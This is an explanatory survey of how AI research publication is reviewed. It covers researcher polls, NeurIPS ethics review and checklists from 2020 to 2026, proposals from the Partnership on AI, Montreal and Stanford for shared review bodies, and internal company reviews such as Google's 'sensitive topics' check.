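Researchers also worry about different harms. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers in the summer of 2024 what one thing worried them most. Most of the 4,260 people in the final sample answered this question. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), inappropriate use (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%), while only 3% named risks to human existence. A panel drawn from this group would probably agree that misuse matters, but its members might look for quite different kinds of misuse. Most of them would also be optimists,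 since 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks.

Beliefs about efficacy concern whether withholding research works, which OpenAI and its critics disputed over GPT-2. Two reviewers can disagree about this even if they agree about timing. If both expect a rival to publish in six months, a sceptic will conclude that withholding is pointless, while a supporter will conclude that defenders have six months to prepare. To settle this, they would need to know what defenders can do in that time, which is why the panels' questions about lead time and central actors are useful.

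Beliefs about future needs concern later systems rather than the research under review. Someone who expects much more dangerous systems to arrive soon has a reason to establish rules now, even if current systems do not need them. OpenAI's staff made this argument when they defended the GPT-2 decision as a rehearsal. Someone who thinks such systems are decades away will see less point in rehearsing.

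Researchers remain far apart on when AI will be able to speed up its own research and development, with each version helping to build a better one. In an online Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26.2% thought such AI already existed, 21.4% expected it within two years, and 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years. The sample is small, but these views differ too much for everyone to agree on how urgently the field needs rules.

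Some of this disagreement is between companies and universities. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at leading companies that AI would soon improve itself at explosive speed. If that is typical, companies that set their own review rules will tend to base them on expectations that many outside researchers do not share. A shared standard would have to address this difference openly.

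The same interviews suggest that companies may withhold models for reasons other than security. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on circumstances. Interviewees cited competitive advantage as a reason to keep such a model internal in 12 interviews, limited computing power in ten, and security, including the fear that others would copy or misuse the model, in six. Participants were split on "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments, but almost all of them favoured measures to increase transparency. As in the 2019 poll, people who disagreed about restriction still wanted companies to be answerable to others.

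### One result, two verdicts

The dinner's list of parameters covers risks and efficacy in some detail, but it has no question about future needs and does not specify how much any factor should count. Two reviewers can therefore answer every question identically and still disagree about what to do.

Suppose that the imaginary company has built the flaw-finding program. It can release everything today, or it can hold back the code and weights for six months while it searches widely used software and reports the flaws to the maintainers. Two reviewers, Amina and Tom, fill in the form together and agree on every entry:

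- A serious attack using the program would cost its victims $50 million.
- The chance of such an attack is 30% if the company releases the program today and 10% if it waits.
- Another laboratory will probably publish a similar program in nine months.
- Six months is long enough for maintainers to repair most of the important flaws.
- Waiting would cost outside users $8 million, mostly small firms that could have found flaws in their own software.

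Waiting lowers the chance of an attack by 20 percentage points, so it prevents an expected $10 million in damage (0.20 × $50 million). Amina weighs a dollar of prevented damage the same as a dollar of lost benefit. Since $10 million is more than $8 million, she votes to wait.

Tom multiplies the $8 million cost of delay by 1.5 because the loss falls on outsiders while the company keeps a powerful tool to itself, and he fears what will happen if this becomes a habit. By his count the delay costs $12 million, which is more than the damage it prevents, so he votes to publish.

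In general, if *w* is the weight a reviewer gives to the cost of delay, waiting is the better choice when

0.20 × $50 million > *w* × $8 million,

which is true when *w* is below 1.25. Amina is on one side of that line and Tom is on the other, though neither holds an extreme view.

The result could change again even if every entry on the form stayed the same. If Tom came to think the company needed practice at withholding research before it built something worse, and valued that practice at $3 million, waiting would be worth $13 million to him and he would vote with Amina.

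Real reviewers would rarely have figures this exact, and small errors in them could matter as much as the weights. If waiting lowered the chance of an attack by only 15 percentage points, it would prevent $7.5 million of expected damage, and Amina would vote to publish too.

A standard would get a single answer from Amina and Tom only if it fixed the weight *w* or gave someone the authority to choose between them. The form does at least show where they disagree, so they don't need to argue about criminals or repair times and can spend the meeting on how much the company owes to the people who would have to wait.

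## NeurIPS: a conference sets rules for its authors

The field has come closest to a shared standard at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the leading venues for machine-learning research. Since 2020, researchers from rival companies and universities have submitted papers there under one set of ethical rules. A paper that raises concern goes through the same procedure whoever wrote it, and the program chairs, who run the selection of papers, make the final decision. But they decide only whether the paper appears at the conference, and a rejected paper can still be made public elsewhere.

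### The 2020 impact statement

The rule began with a paragraph in the 2020 call for papers, which Ofer quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers*. Authors had to include a statement of their work's potential broader impact on society, both good and bad. The organisers could reject a paper on ethical grounds however good the science was. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors whose work was very theoretical could write that it did not apply to them.

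Ordinary reviewers judged the science and could flag a paper for ethical concerns. A separate pool of 22 ethics reviewers then assessed the flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) quotes Littman, an organiser, as saying that such papers would also need a positive assessment from the ethics reviewers.

Of more than 9,400 submissions, 13 reached the ethics reviewers. The organisers rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions such as rewriting the impact statement or removing a problematic dataset. These figures come from the chairs' account, quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). The blogger could imagine good reasons for the four rejections but could not tell what criteria the organisers had used. He or she also warned of a fine line between enforcing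 ethics and rejecting papers because somebody dislikes their results or research questions.

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Half were no longer than 138 words. Authors opted out in about 10% of papers, sometimes writing only "Not applicable". They did so most often in theory papers (25%) and rarely in applied ones (2%), roughly as the organisers had intended.

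Authors tended to emphasise the benefits. Statements contained an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", though Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, since an author can mention a benefit, such as a use in healthcare, without using any synonym of "positive". Privacy was a more prominent worry than misuse, with the word "privacy" appearing 403 times across all the statements and "malicious" 113 times.

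The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. But in a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. NeurIPS required authors to write a statement but did not require it to be good. Authors also disagreed about what the statement was for. Some considered only effects within the next six months, and others wrote about reproducibility.

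### The 2021 checklist

In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors had wanted more guidance and flexibility. Authors answered questions about reproducibility, research ethics and social impact, including whether they had discussed potential negative effects, and "no" was an acceptable answer. They could put that discussion anywhere in the paper, but it had to fit within the page limit, which the organisers raised from eight pages to nine.

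The ethics reviewers' role also changed. They could comment on a paper but could not reject it. The program chairs kept that power for extreme cases.

Once the statement became optional, most authors stopped writing one. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 32.9% of them, compared with about 90% a year earlier. The search could have missed discussions that used other words, but Liu and colleagues read a dozen of the papers without a match and found none.

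They then read 231 of the statements closely. Only 11% contained a proposal for reducing the harm, and about 2% described a measure the authors had already put in place. A publication reviewer would want information about such measures most, because it affects how the work should be released.

### What happened to flagged papers

The 2021 organisers wanted ethics review to be educational, so they sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, including papers likely to fail on technical grounds. This is the main reason the number of papers given ethics review rose so sharply after the first year.

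| Year | Submissions | Papers in ethics review | Ethics reviewers | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 assessed | 22 | 4 |
| 2021 (main track) | 9,122 | 265 flagged | 105 | 1 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 flagged | 128 | No total published |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 flagged | 396 | No total published |

The 2022 and 2023 rows include a separate track for datasets and benchmarks. The number flagged in 2022 is from NeurIPS (2023), but the 2022 chairs had counted 500.

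*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of any year. Eight papers received conditional acceptances for ethical reasons, and all eight were eventually accepted. The chairs rejected one paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the deadline. In the datasets track, ethical concerns contributed to one further rejection.

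Much of this work dealt with matters other than the downstream consequences of publishing. Reviewers flagged 52 papers for potentially harmful applications, 51 for privacy and security, including consent, and 47 for research integrity, including plagiarism. Some cases did concern how work was released. A few authors had attacked publicly deployed AI systems without properly warning the operators before publication, and ethics reviewers sometimes recommended limits on who could get the data or code.

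#### How often ethics reviewers agreed

Two ethics reviewers read most of the flagged papers in 2021, and each could tick a box to say that a paper had no ethical issue. The percentages that Bengio and colleagues published work out as follows:

| Verdict of the two ethics reviewers | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Both saw an issue | 39% |
| One saw an issue and the other did not | 26% |
| Neither saw an issue | 35% |

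The reviewers agreed on about 74% of papers. Two people ticking the box at random, at the same rate, would have agreed on about half, so the reviewers were applying some shared standard. They disagreed more often, on about 35% of papers, about whether the authors had properly acknowledged the issue.

Technical reviewing is not much more consistent. In the same year, NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same 10% of its submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed about acceptance for 23% of the papers. The figures are not strictly comparable, since a committee pools several opinions and an ethics reviewer gives only one. Still, someone who accepts technical review despite its inconsistency has little reason to dismiss ethics review for being inconsistent.

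Flagging was far less consistent. Among 882 papers that went to two committees, one set of committees flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Whether a paper received any ethics review therefore depended largely on who read it. This inconsistency matters more than disagreement among ethics reviewers, because they never see a paper that nobody flags. Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found papers that reviewers had missed, on surveillance and on generating faces or voices.

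Some flags in 2022 were mistakes. According to *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022), reviewers flagged 115 main-track papers without choosing a category, and the ethics chairs found no apparent problem in 103 of them. People also asked whether ethical issues alone could get a technically sound paper rejected, though the organisers had rejected four for that reason in 2020. In the datasets track, the ethics chairs recommended rejecting or conditionally accepting four papers over serious concerns, but left the decision to the track's chairs.

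In 2023, the organisers responded by requiring main-track reviewers to name at least one area of concern. They also published a full Code of Ethics that year. Later results are harder to follow. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) covers 21,575 main-track submissions but contains no figures on ethics review.

### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The arrangement has changed little since. In 2025, NeurIPS did not require a separate section on broader impacts. It told reviewers to flag questionable papers, and ethics reviewers would then join the committee handling those papers.

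The 2026 checklist has 16 questions. Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" to each and justify the answer in a sentence or two. Three questions bear directly on publication review: whether the research follows the Code of Ethics, whether the paper discusses positive and negative social impacts, and whether it describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The chairs reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but under NeurIPS's instructions, answering "No" or "N/A" is generally not a reason for rejection.

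NeurIPS (2026) sets out the code in its main-track handbook. Authors should release high-risk models with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. Those who expose a security weakness should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. The conference does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Penalties for violations can include withdrawing a paper's published status and informing the authors' institutions.

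Suppose the laboratory with the video-synthesis model submitted its work to NeurIPS in 2026. It would have to declare that the model could help people impersonate others, and describe any safeguards. A reviewer who was still worried could flag the paper under "deception and harassment". The ethics reviewers might recommend withholding the weights, the laboratory could reply, and the ordinary reviewers and the area chair (who oversees a group of papers) would consider both. In an extreme case, the program chairs could reject the paper. No rule fixes how much risk is too much, so a disagreement like Amina and Tom's would still depend on someone's judgement.

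The laboratory would have some protection from the conflict the Partnership on AI imagined, in which a conference rejects a paper because its authors responsibly withheld their data. NeurIPS reviewers cannot reject a paper simply for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. Authors must offer some reasonable way to check the results, which can be limited access to a hosted model.

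NeurIPS (2026) describes ethics review as neither disciplinary nor punitive. When the organisers have rejected papers for gross violations, they have given the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

### Burden, box-ticking and concealment

Ethics reviewing takes time. In 2021 each ethics reviewer had four or five papers on average, and many found that they had to read a whole paper to judge whether its authors had dealt with a problem. Growth in submissions adds to this work, but it is still manageable. If reviewers had flagged papers in 2025 at the 2023 main-track rate of 3.2%, they would have flagged about 690. With two reviews per paper and five papers per person, these would have required about 276 ethics reviewers, fewer than the 396 who volunteered in 2023. The ordinary reviewers, who have to notice problems first, are a bigger difficulty. The 2025 main track had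 20,518 of them, many papers went to less experienced people, and the chairs reported signs of fatigue.

Box-ticking is easier to demonstrate. *ModHiFi* (2025), a paper on modifying trained models that uses the NeurIPS checklist, answers "No" on social impacts, explaining that the research is foundational and not tied to any application. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), on statistical methods, also answers "No". It briefly mentions a benefit, making it harder to massage data into a significant result, but doesn't address any harms.

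These answers follow the rules and may be the right ones. The organisers expect many papers to be foundational, and they do not want researchers who develop a general training method to speculate that it could speed up the making of fake videos. A candid "No" is more useful to a reviewer than a paragraph of filler. But an author whose work does carry a risk can give the same short answer, and the risk is then caught only if a reviewer notices it.

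Authors may also leave out a risk because they fear that admitting it will lead to rejection. NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward candour about harms rather than punish it. Leaving out a risk can also draw criticism, and in 2021 ethics reviewers often asked authors to discuss a problem they had omitted. But the conference accepted only 16% of flagged papers that year, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. The flag did not necessarily cause the difference, because some reviewers flagged papers they thought were badly presented, but the lower rate might well persuade an author to say less. The cheerful tone of the 2020 statements could reflect this fear, or it could just as easily mean that authors had never thought about the harms.

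### How far the rule spread

Other conferences borrowed from NeurIPS. By 2021, several had taken steps to set ethical expectations, including ACL and EMNLP (both language processing), CVPR (computer vision) and ICLR (machine learning), according to Bengio and colleagues. CVPR adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022, according to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022), but only "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work.

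The language-processing conferences followed NeurIPS more closely. ACL Rolling Review, which handles their submissions, bases its checklist largely on the NeurIPS one and expects authors to discuss social impacts in the paper. It announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that the completed checklist would appear with each accepted paper from EMNLP 2025 onward, so readers can also check the answers.

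ACL also reduces the ethics review workload by having ethics chairs screen flagged papers first. Its *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) record 391 flagged papers, of which the chairs identified 75 that needed a full ethics review. The committee recommended rejecting four. Reviewers must justify each flag, and ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* warn that too many flags could hold up valuable research.

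In this way, a shared standard can grow without a central authority, as one conference tries a rule and others copy the parts they like. Most of what the conferences share is a set of questions for authors. Each conference still has its own chairs, who can reach their own verdict on the same paper.

### What a conference cannot control

A conference reviews research after the work is finished. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) argues for starting earlier, before researchers choose their data and models. Stanford University does this by tying review to funding. In *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, Srikumar (2022) describes how applicants must identify risks to society and explain how the design of their research will reduce them.

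By the time a conference acts, the paper may also be public. NeurIPS allows authors to post preprints before and during review. In 2026 the main period for ethics review ran from 6 to 20 July, with emergency reviews until 13 August. If the video laboratory had posted its paper and model weights online when it submitted, anyone could have downloaded them weeks before an ethics reviewer read the paper. The chairs could then reject the paper, but they could not retrieve copies of the model that people had already downloaded. Authors can also choose to make a rejected paper public on OpenReview, the website where NeurIPS conducts its reviews.

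The conference's power over authors depends on how much they want to be accepted. It has considerable power over a doctoral student who needs publications to get a job, but much less over a company that can attract attention with a post on its own website. OpenAI presented GPT-3 at NeurIPS in 2020 and wrote the longest impact statement there. Three years later, it released GPT-4 with its own technical report, which was much less detailed than the GPT-3 paper.

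Conference rules can still influence companies indirectly. Luccioni and colleagues wrote that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had cited the NeurIPS process as one reason for their internal reviews. But those organisations could still decide what their reviews would cover.

OpenAI and Anthropic announced the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 directly, without going through a conference. Conferences can review only the papers that authors submit, so they could not have reviewed these findings first.

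## Proposals for a common review body, 2020 to 2022

Between 2020 and 2022, several groups proposed rules or review bodies that would cover more of the field than a single conference. The Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, a project page from around 2020, lists problems that can arise when organisations review their research separately. A company might delay a release to work on safeguards while a competitor launches a similar system without them. A talented young researcher might choose an employer that doesn't review research, because publishing everything helps a career. A company might also keep research secret for commercial reasons and claim that it is being responsible.

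As one remedy, the Partnership on AI considered a shared pool of experts. The laboratory with the video-synthesis model could have asked for advice before deciding what to release. The Partnership on AI would have picked suitable advisers, such as security specialists, social scientists and members of communities that the model might harm. Non-disclosure agreements would have barred them from passing anything to competitors. A laboratory that took their advice might have earned a certificate, but it would still have decided for itself what to release.

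The project also looked for ways to let researchers delay publication without losing credit for a discovery. Researchers could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of the paper. When they later released the paper, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the text had existed when the hash was published. Conferences and employers would have to recognise such claims, so one laboratory could not introduce the system alone.

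### The Montreal report and the "black market" objection

In May 2020 the Partnership on AI held two workshops with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research group. The institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), which came out of the workshops, calls a standardised approach across many jurisdictions "essential" and suggests working with the Committee on Publication Ethics, an organisation that advises editors and publishers.

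The institute also outlined a way for reviewers to score a paper. They would start from a common list of risks, each with a fixed weight for how dangerous its consequences could be. Each reviewer would rate the likelihood of every risk from 0 to 5, multiply each rating by the weight, and add up the results. The paper's score would be the average of the reviewers' totals:

score = (1/*n*) × Σ<sub>*j*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>* × *s<sub>ij</sub>*

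Here *n* is the number of reviewers, *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of risk *i*, and *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the likelihood reviewer *j* assigns to that risk. The institute did not publish a list of weights, so the figures below for the video model are invented.

| Risk | Weight | First reviewer's likelihood | Second reviewer's likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by impersonation | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Fake videos of politicians | 10 | 2 | 1 |
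| Harassment | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Weighted total | | 70 | 58 |

The average is 64. If the threshold were 60, the score would exceed it, and the venue could reject the paper, send it to outside experts or publish it under stricter conditions.

Fixed weights would produce a definite result even when reviewers disagree, unlike the form that Amina and Tom filled in. But the score leaves out what they disagreed about, the benefits of publishing and the drawbacks of delay. Adding up the risks can also rank many minor risks above one very grave one. Ten minor risks, each with a weight of 2 and a likelihood of 3, total 60, while one very grave risk with a weight of 10 and the maximum likelihood scores only 50. The institute accepted that its method could wrongly rate a model as low-risk, but thought that strict review of every paper was unrealistic because there are so many.

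The institute considered the objection that any strict standard could create a "black market" for research. Authors whose papers were too risky for journals might circulate them in other ways. The work could become more dangerous because it would escape mainstream criticism.

The institute replied that most AI researchers work for universities or companies and need recognised publications to advance their careers. They would gain little from releasing a paper that no reputable venue would accept, and would have a reason to choose safer projects. The institute added that acceptance by a respected journal can itself do harm, by bringing risky work to wide attention and making readers less likely to question it.

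This reply is convincing about a doctoral student who wants an academic job, but less so about people who do not need a journal, such as the Brown University students who put their copy of GPT-2 online in 2019. "Black market" is also a misleading name for what usually happens, since authors can post a rejected paper openly as a preprint, where other researchers can still criticise it.

The institute also worried about abuse of the rules. A publisher with a conflict of interest could suppress a paper by exaggerating its dangers, and reviewers could use safety as a pretext for excluding researchers from marginalised groups. It therefore proposed a right of appeal and a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for each rejection. The list would help outsiders detect bias, but it could also direct criminals to the most dangerous work.

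### The 2021 white paper

In May 2021, the Partnership on AI published its own recommendations for individual researchers, research team leaders, and conferences and journals in the white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research*.

| Addressed to | Recommendation | What it could involve |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Report more in papers | The size of the advance, the reason for the work, its possible consequences and the computing power used |
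| Researchers | Make it normal to discuss consequences | A seminar on the possible effects of one's own project |
| Research leaders | Review consequences earlier | Questions about harm while a project is still an idea |
| Research leaders | Commend people who identify harms | Public support for a researcher who points out a danger in the team's work |
| Conferences and journals | Assess how well authors discuss consequences | An impact statement, or a discussion within the paper |
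| Conferences and journals | Review risky papers separately | A panel from several disciplines that looks for a safe way to publish |

If authors report how much computing power they used to train a model, as requested, reviewers can estimate what a wrongdoer would need to build a similar one.

#### How much authors should write

The Partnership on AI's rule of thumb was that the amount of original reflection on a paper's societal effects should be proportional to the paper's contribution. A paper presenting a small improvement could include a short statement and cite someone else's fuller discussion, while one presenting a major advance would need a substantial discussion of its own.

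Authors should concentrate on what their work newly makes possible. Suppose earlier video models needed an hour of recorded speech and a laboratory's new model needs a minute. The paper on the new model should discuss the people scammers can now imitate because a minute of their speech is online. It need not repeat everything others have written about fake video.

The Partnership on AI acknowledged that the rule has a weakness, because a small technical improvement can have large effects if it makes a harmful technology cheap or reliable enough for wide use. The Partnership left such cases to the separate review. It also warned that authors might understate their contribution to avoid the extra work. That temptation is probably limited at competitive conferences, where authors have a strong incentive to convince reviewers that their work is new.

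#### Two separate judgements

Ordinary reviewers would judge only how well the authors had discussed the consequences of their work, much as they judge the treatment of earlier research. A careless discussion would count against a paper even if its method was harmless. The separate panel would decide whether the work was too dangerous to publish, so a paper that discussed a grave danger well would satisfy the reviewers but still go to the panel.

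The Partnership on AI had two reasons for this separation. The first was that assessing consequences takes different expertise from assessing a scientific argument. The second was that authors would learn to list fewer dangers if the panel relied only on their lists, so the panel should gather other evidence too. Gathering other evidence reduces the incentive to hide a risk but does not remove it, because a candid author is still more likely to attract the panel's attention.

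#### Risk levels and an advisory body

The Partnership on AI hoped that its proposed risk levels would make these judgements less subjective. The white paper lists six factors in all that might raise a project's level:

- The technique makes some activity possible on a vastly larger scale.
- The research affects vulnerable communities or involves protected characteristics, such as race.
- It is a significant advance in a contentious area.
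- It departs radically from the usual designs in machine learning.
- It makes it possible to impersonate people or imitate human abilities.
- Its applications could violate human rights or civil liberties, or weaken institutions.

The Partnership on AI called this list incomplete. It wanted projects with any of these features to receive extra scrutiny, but stressed that they are not necessarily harmful. Funders could also use the levels to decide what to support.

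A working scheme would need much more than the white paper provides. The biosafety levels that inspired the idea specify which precautions a laboratory should take, but the white paper does not define the AI levels, attach any measures to them or say how many factors move a project up a level. The factors also measure different things, so a reviewer would have to treat a radically new design as a higher risk even if it had no foreseeable harmful use.

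The white paper also encourages the field to explore an advisory body like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on biological research that others could misuse. The Partnership on AI noted that a national board would need counterparts in other countries and that it was unclear how much effect such advice has.

#### Where the white paper stops short

The 2019 poll by Leibowicz and colleagues had found a consensus that any restrictions on openness should follow standardised norms, but the white paper does not set out such norms. The Partnership on AI found it difficult to recommend universal editorial policies because AI has so many kinds of conferences, workshops and journals. It also found no consensus on which research counts as risky. Journals that wrote guidelines for stem cell research could draw on the work of an international society in that field, but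 AI had no equivalent.

The white paper leaves internal review to each organisation. Research leaders can set up a formal approval process or talk regularly with their teams about possible harms. It notes that companies rarely publish details of their internal reviews, and asks them to "ideally" discuss their methods in public. A company could follow this recommendation without letting outsiders check how it makes decisions.

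This caution partly reflects the Partnership on AI's doubts about its own proposals. It feared that clumsy rules would cause resentment, that completing a procedure would give reviewers a false sense of security, and that a published list of possible misuses could guide criminals. It still considered wide publication the responsible choice for most research.

### The Stanford review board

The most detailed plan for a common body came from Stanford University, in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022). Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many different tasks. Developers' release policies differed widely in May 2022. Meta and the research group EleutherAI favoured broad release, OpenAI offered access through an online service, and Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their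 largest models.

Liang and colleagues called it "problematic" for each developer to set its policy independently, for two main reasons. A single developer could cause great harm by releasing an unsafe model. Developers working alone would also have to rediscover the same problems, which would hurt both them and the public. The researchers did not expect everyone to agree on a policy, and thought the more important question was how the community should decide.

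They proposed a foundation models review board to handle requests from outside researchers. It would work as follows:

1. A developer announces which models are available and which research on them it considers most important.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, setting out the aim, the kind of access needed, and a plan for managing ethical and security risks.
3. At least three members of the board, one of them from the developer, review the proposal. They consider its scientific merit, its importance and the quality of its ethics statement, and can question the researcher. The chairs then recommend approving, rejecting or deferring it.
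4. The developer makes the final decision.
5. If the developer approves the proposal, it gives the researcher the agreed access.

The board's members would come from universities, companies and civil society. Liang and colleagues thought the public would not trust a board dominated by developers, but a board without them might achieve little. Norms would develop from individual decisions, somewhat as courts build up case law. If the board approved access to a video model's weights for one team building detectors, the next team could cite that decision.

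The board would have changed how OpenAI dealt with outside researchers such as Rowan Zellers's group, which was offered only limited access to GPT-2 in 2019. Under the Stanford plan, at least two people from outside OpenAI would have read a proposal explaining why the group needed the weights. OpenAI could still have refused access, but the public would have known if it went against the board's advice.

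In the first section's terms, the plan is a shared procedure with a separate decision-maker for each company. It would help most with developers that restrict access to their models, because researchers have to request it. A developer that publishes its weights has no requests to send to a board. The plan therefore does little about the first danger Liang and colleagues named, a single developer releasing an unsafe model. It also excludes commercial products, although a company can make a model available to millions of people through them.

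### The companies' joint principles

About two weeks later, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, agreed on a shorter document that did not propose a review body. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) lists the principles they wrote together under three headings: prohibiting misuse, reducing unintentional harm, and working with other people affected by the models.

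Under the more specific principles, providers should publish rules that forbid uses such as spam and fraud, and enforce them by limiting how much each customer uses the model, filtering content or approving applications in advance. They should also document known weaknesses and publish what they learn about safety and misuse. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft added statements of support.

The companies hoped that the principles would be useful for every kind of release, but had based them on experience with online services. When people run a model on their own computers, for example, the provider cannot limit how often they use it. The principles contain no test for when to withhold a model or a paper, and nobody outside a company is responsible for checking whether it follows them. In his statement of support, Percy Liang of the Stanford group called for more voices from universities and civil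 society, and wrote that the legitimacy of the process matters as well as the result.

### What became of the proposals

The white paper directly influenced at least one journal. Srikumar records that *Nature Machine Intelligence* cited it in a 2021 editorial announcing a new rule requiring authors to include an ethical statement if their research involves identifying people or related sensitive data. The rule is much narrower than the white paper's proposal, which covers the consequences of any AI research.

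By December 2022, most conferences and journals had not introduced any ethics review. Srikumar reported several obstacles. Researchers feared restrictions on open inquiry, some felt unqualified to predict social effects, and the pressure to publish left little time for reflection. Because few venues had tried ethics review, there was also little evidence about which methods worked. Srikumar therefore called for more experiments and suggested that venues could begin with voluntary review.

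Conference organisers described similar difficulties at a workshop in February 2022. According to Partnership on AI, Ada Lovelace Institute and CIFAR's *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), reviewers already had heavy workloads, and organisers struggled to find people with the right expertise. Deborah Raji, who had helped to run ethics review at NeurIPS, wanted conferences to unify their rules, because differing rules make it harder to hold authors accountable. The three host organisations instead published a "menu of options" for conferences to try. One option was for conferences to share a list of experts, which would have been a modest version of the pool the Partnership on AI had imagined.

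The Partnership on AI (2023) then turned from research papers to the release of models. In October 2023, it announced voluntary guidance for model developers, after consulting people from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other organisations. *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* sorts models into three levels of capability and four types of release, and gives developers a list of practices for their model's level and release type. The video model would fall into the middle level, because its output could be hard to tell from reality.

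The guidance keeps part of the 2021 idea of risk levels but applies it to models. It still leaves release decisions to developers. Even for specialised models, the lowest of the three levels, each developer should set up its own review process, with guidelines on when not to release. The expanded *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) also covers companies that adapt models, host them or build applications with them. In September 2026, the older project's page still presented the white paper as its product.

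The white paper partly explains this change of subject. It noted that AI often has no clear line between publishing research and launching a product, and it listed common rules for products as further work. The Partnership on AI also cited the rapid progress of language models when it released the 2023 guidance. The companies' own priorities probably mattered too, though this is not documented. By 2023 they were putting their most important models on the market, and a review designed for papers might never have covered them.

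The Partnership on AI listed one of the Montreal workshops among its consultations for the white paper. The recommendations did not include the institute's numerical score. The institute had also hoped for a recognised standard-setter, but by early 2023 AI still had no standards body for decisions about release.

Developers continued to set separate policies after the Stanford proposal. In December 2023, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) published a policy brief with the Stanford centre that Liang directed. The brief described models ranging from fully closed to openly available, with open release the most common approach among models that developers had publicly disclosed. According to Open Future's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), the brief credited open models with countering market concentration, encouraging innovation and improving transparency,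 and urged policymakers to avoid harming them by accident.

One conjecture is that the growing supply of open models weakened the case for a board, since a researcher who can download a capable model such as Meta's Llama 2 has less need to apply for access to a closed one. Another is that developers who preferred to choose their own research partners had little reason to join a board with no power over them.

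The three companies had called their 2022 principles preliminary and promised to update them with the wider community, but OpenAI's website still showed the original text in August 2026. The companies gave no reason there, but they may have put their efforts into later agreements, such as the Partnership on AI's guidance and the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. The principles would have been of little use to OpenAI and Anthropic when they had to decide how much to reveal about the cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026, because the principles cover how companies provide language models to customers and have no rule for dangerous discoveries that a company makes with its own models.

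## Review inside companies and research institutes

With no common review body, companies and research institutes have kept writing their own rules. Some are meant to prevent misuse, and others to protect trade secrets, a company's reputation or its lead over competitors. A single internal procedure often serves several of these purposes.

### Google's "sensitive topics"

Google's 2019 statement described a review for potential abuse of its research. In 2020 the company added another check with broader aims. *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal, describes the check, based on internal web pages and accounts from staff. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up certain subjects. Some, such as face analysis and software that sorts people by race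 or political affiliation, have obvious potential for misuse. But the list also included the oil industry, insurance, China, and studies of bias in Google's own services.

Google already checked papers for trade secrets and similar problems, so this was an extra round. In at least three cases, the company asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Reuters described changes to these papers:

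| Subject of the paper | Before company review | After company review |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | Concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation; a mention of YouTube | A statement that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity; no Google products named |
| AI for understanding a foreign language | A reference to mistakes by Google Translate | Softer wording, with the use of Google Translate and the correction of bad translations in separate sentences |
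| Language models that repeat their training data | A discussion of possible breaches of copyright and European privacy law | No discussion of the legal risks |

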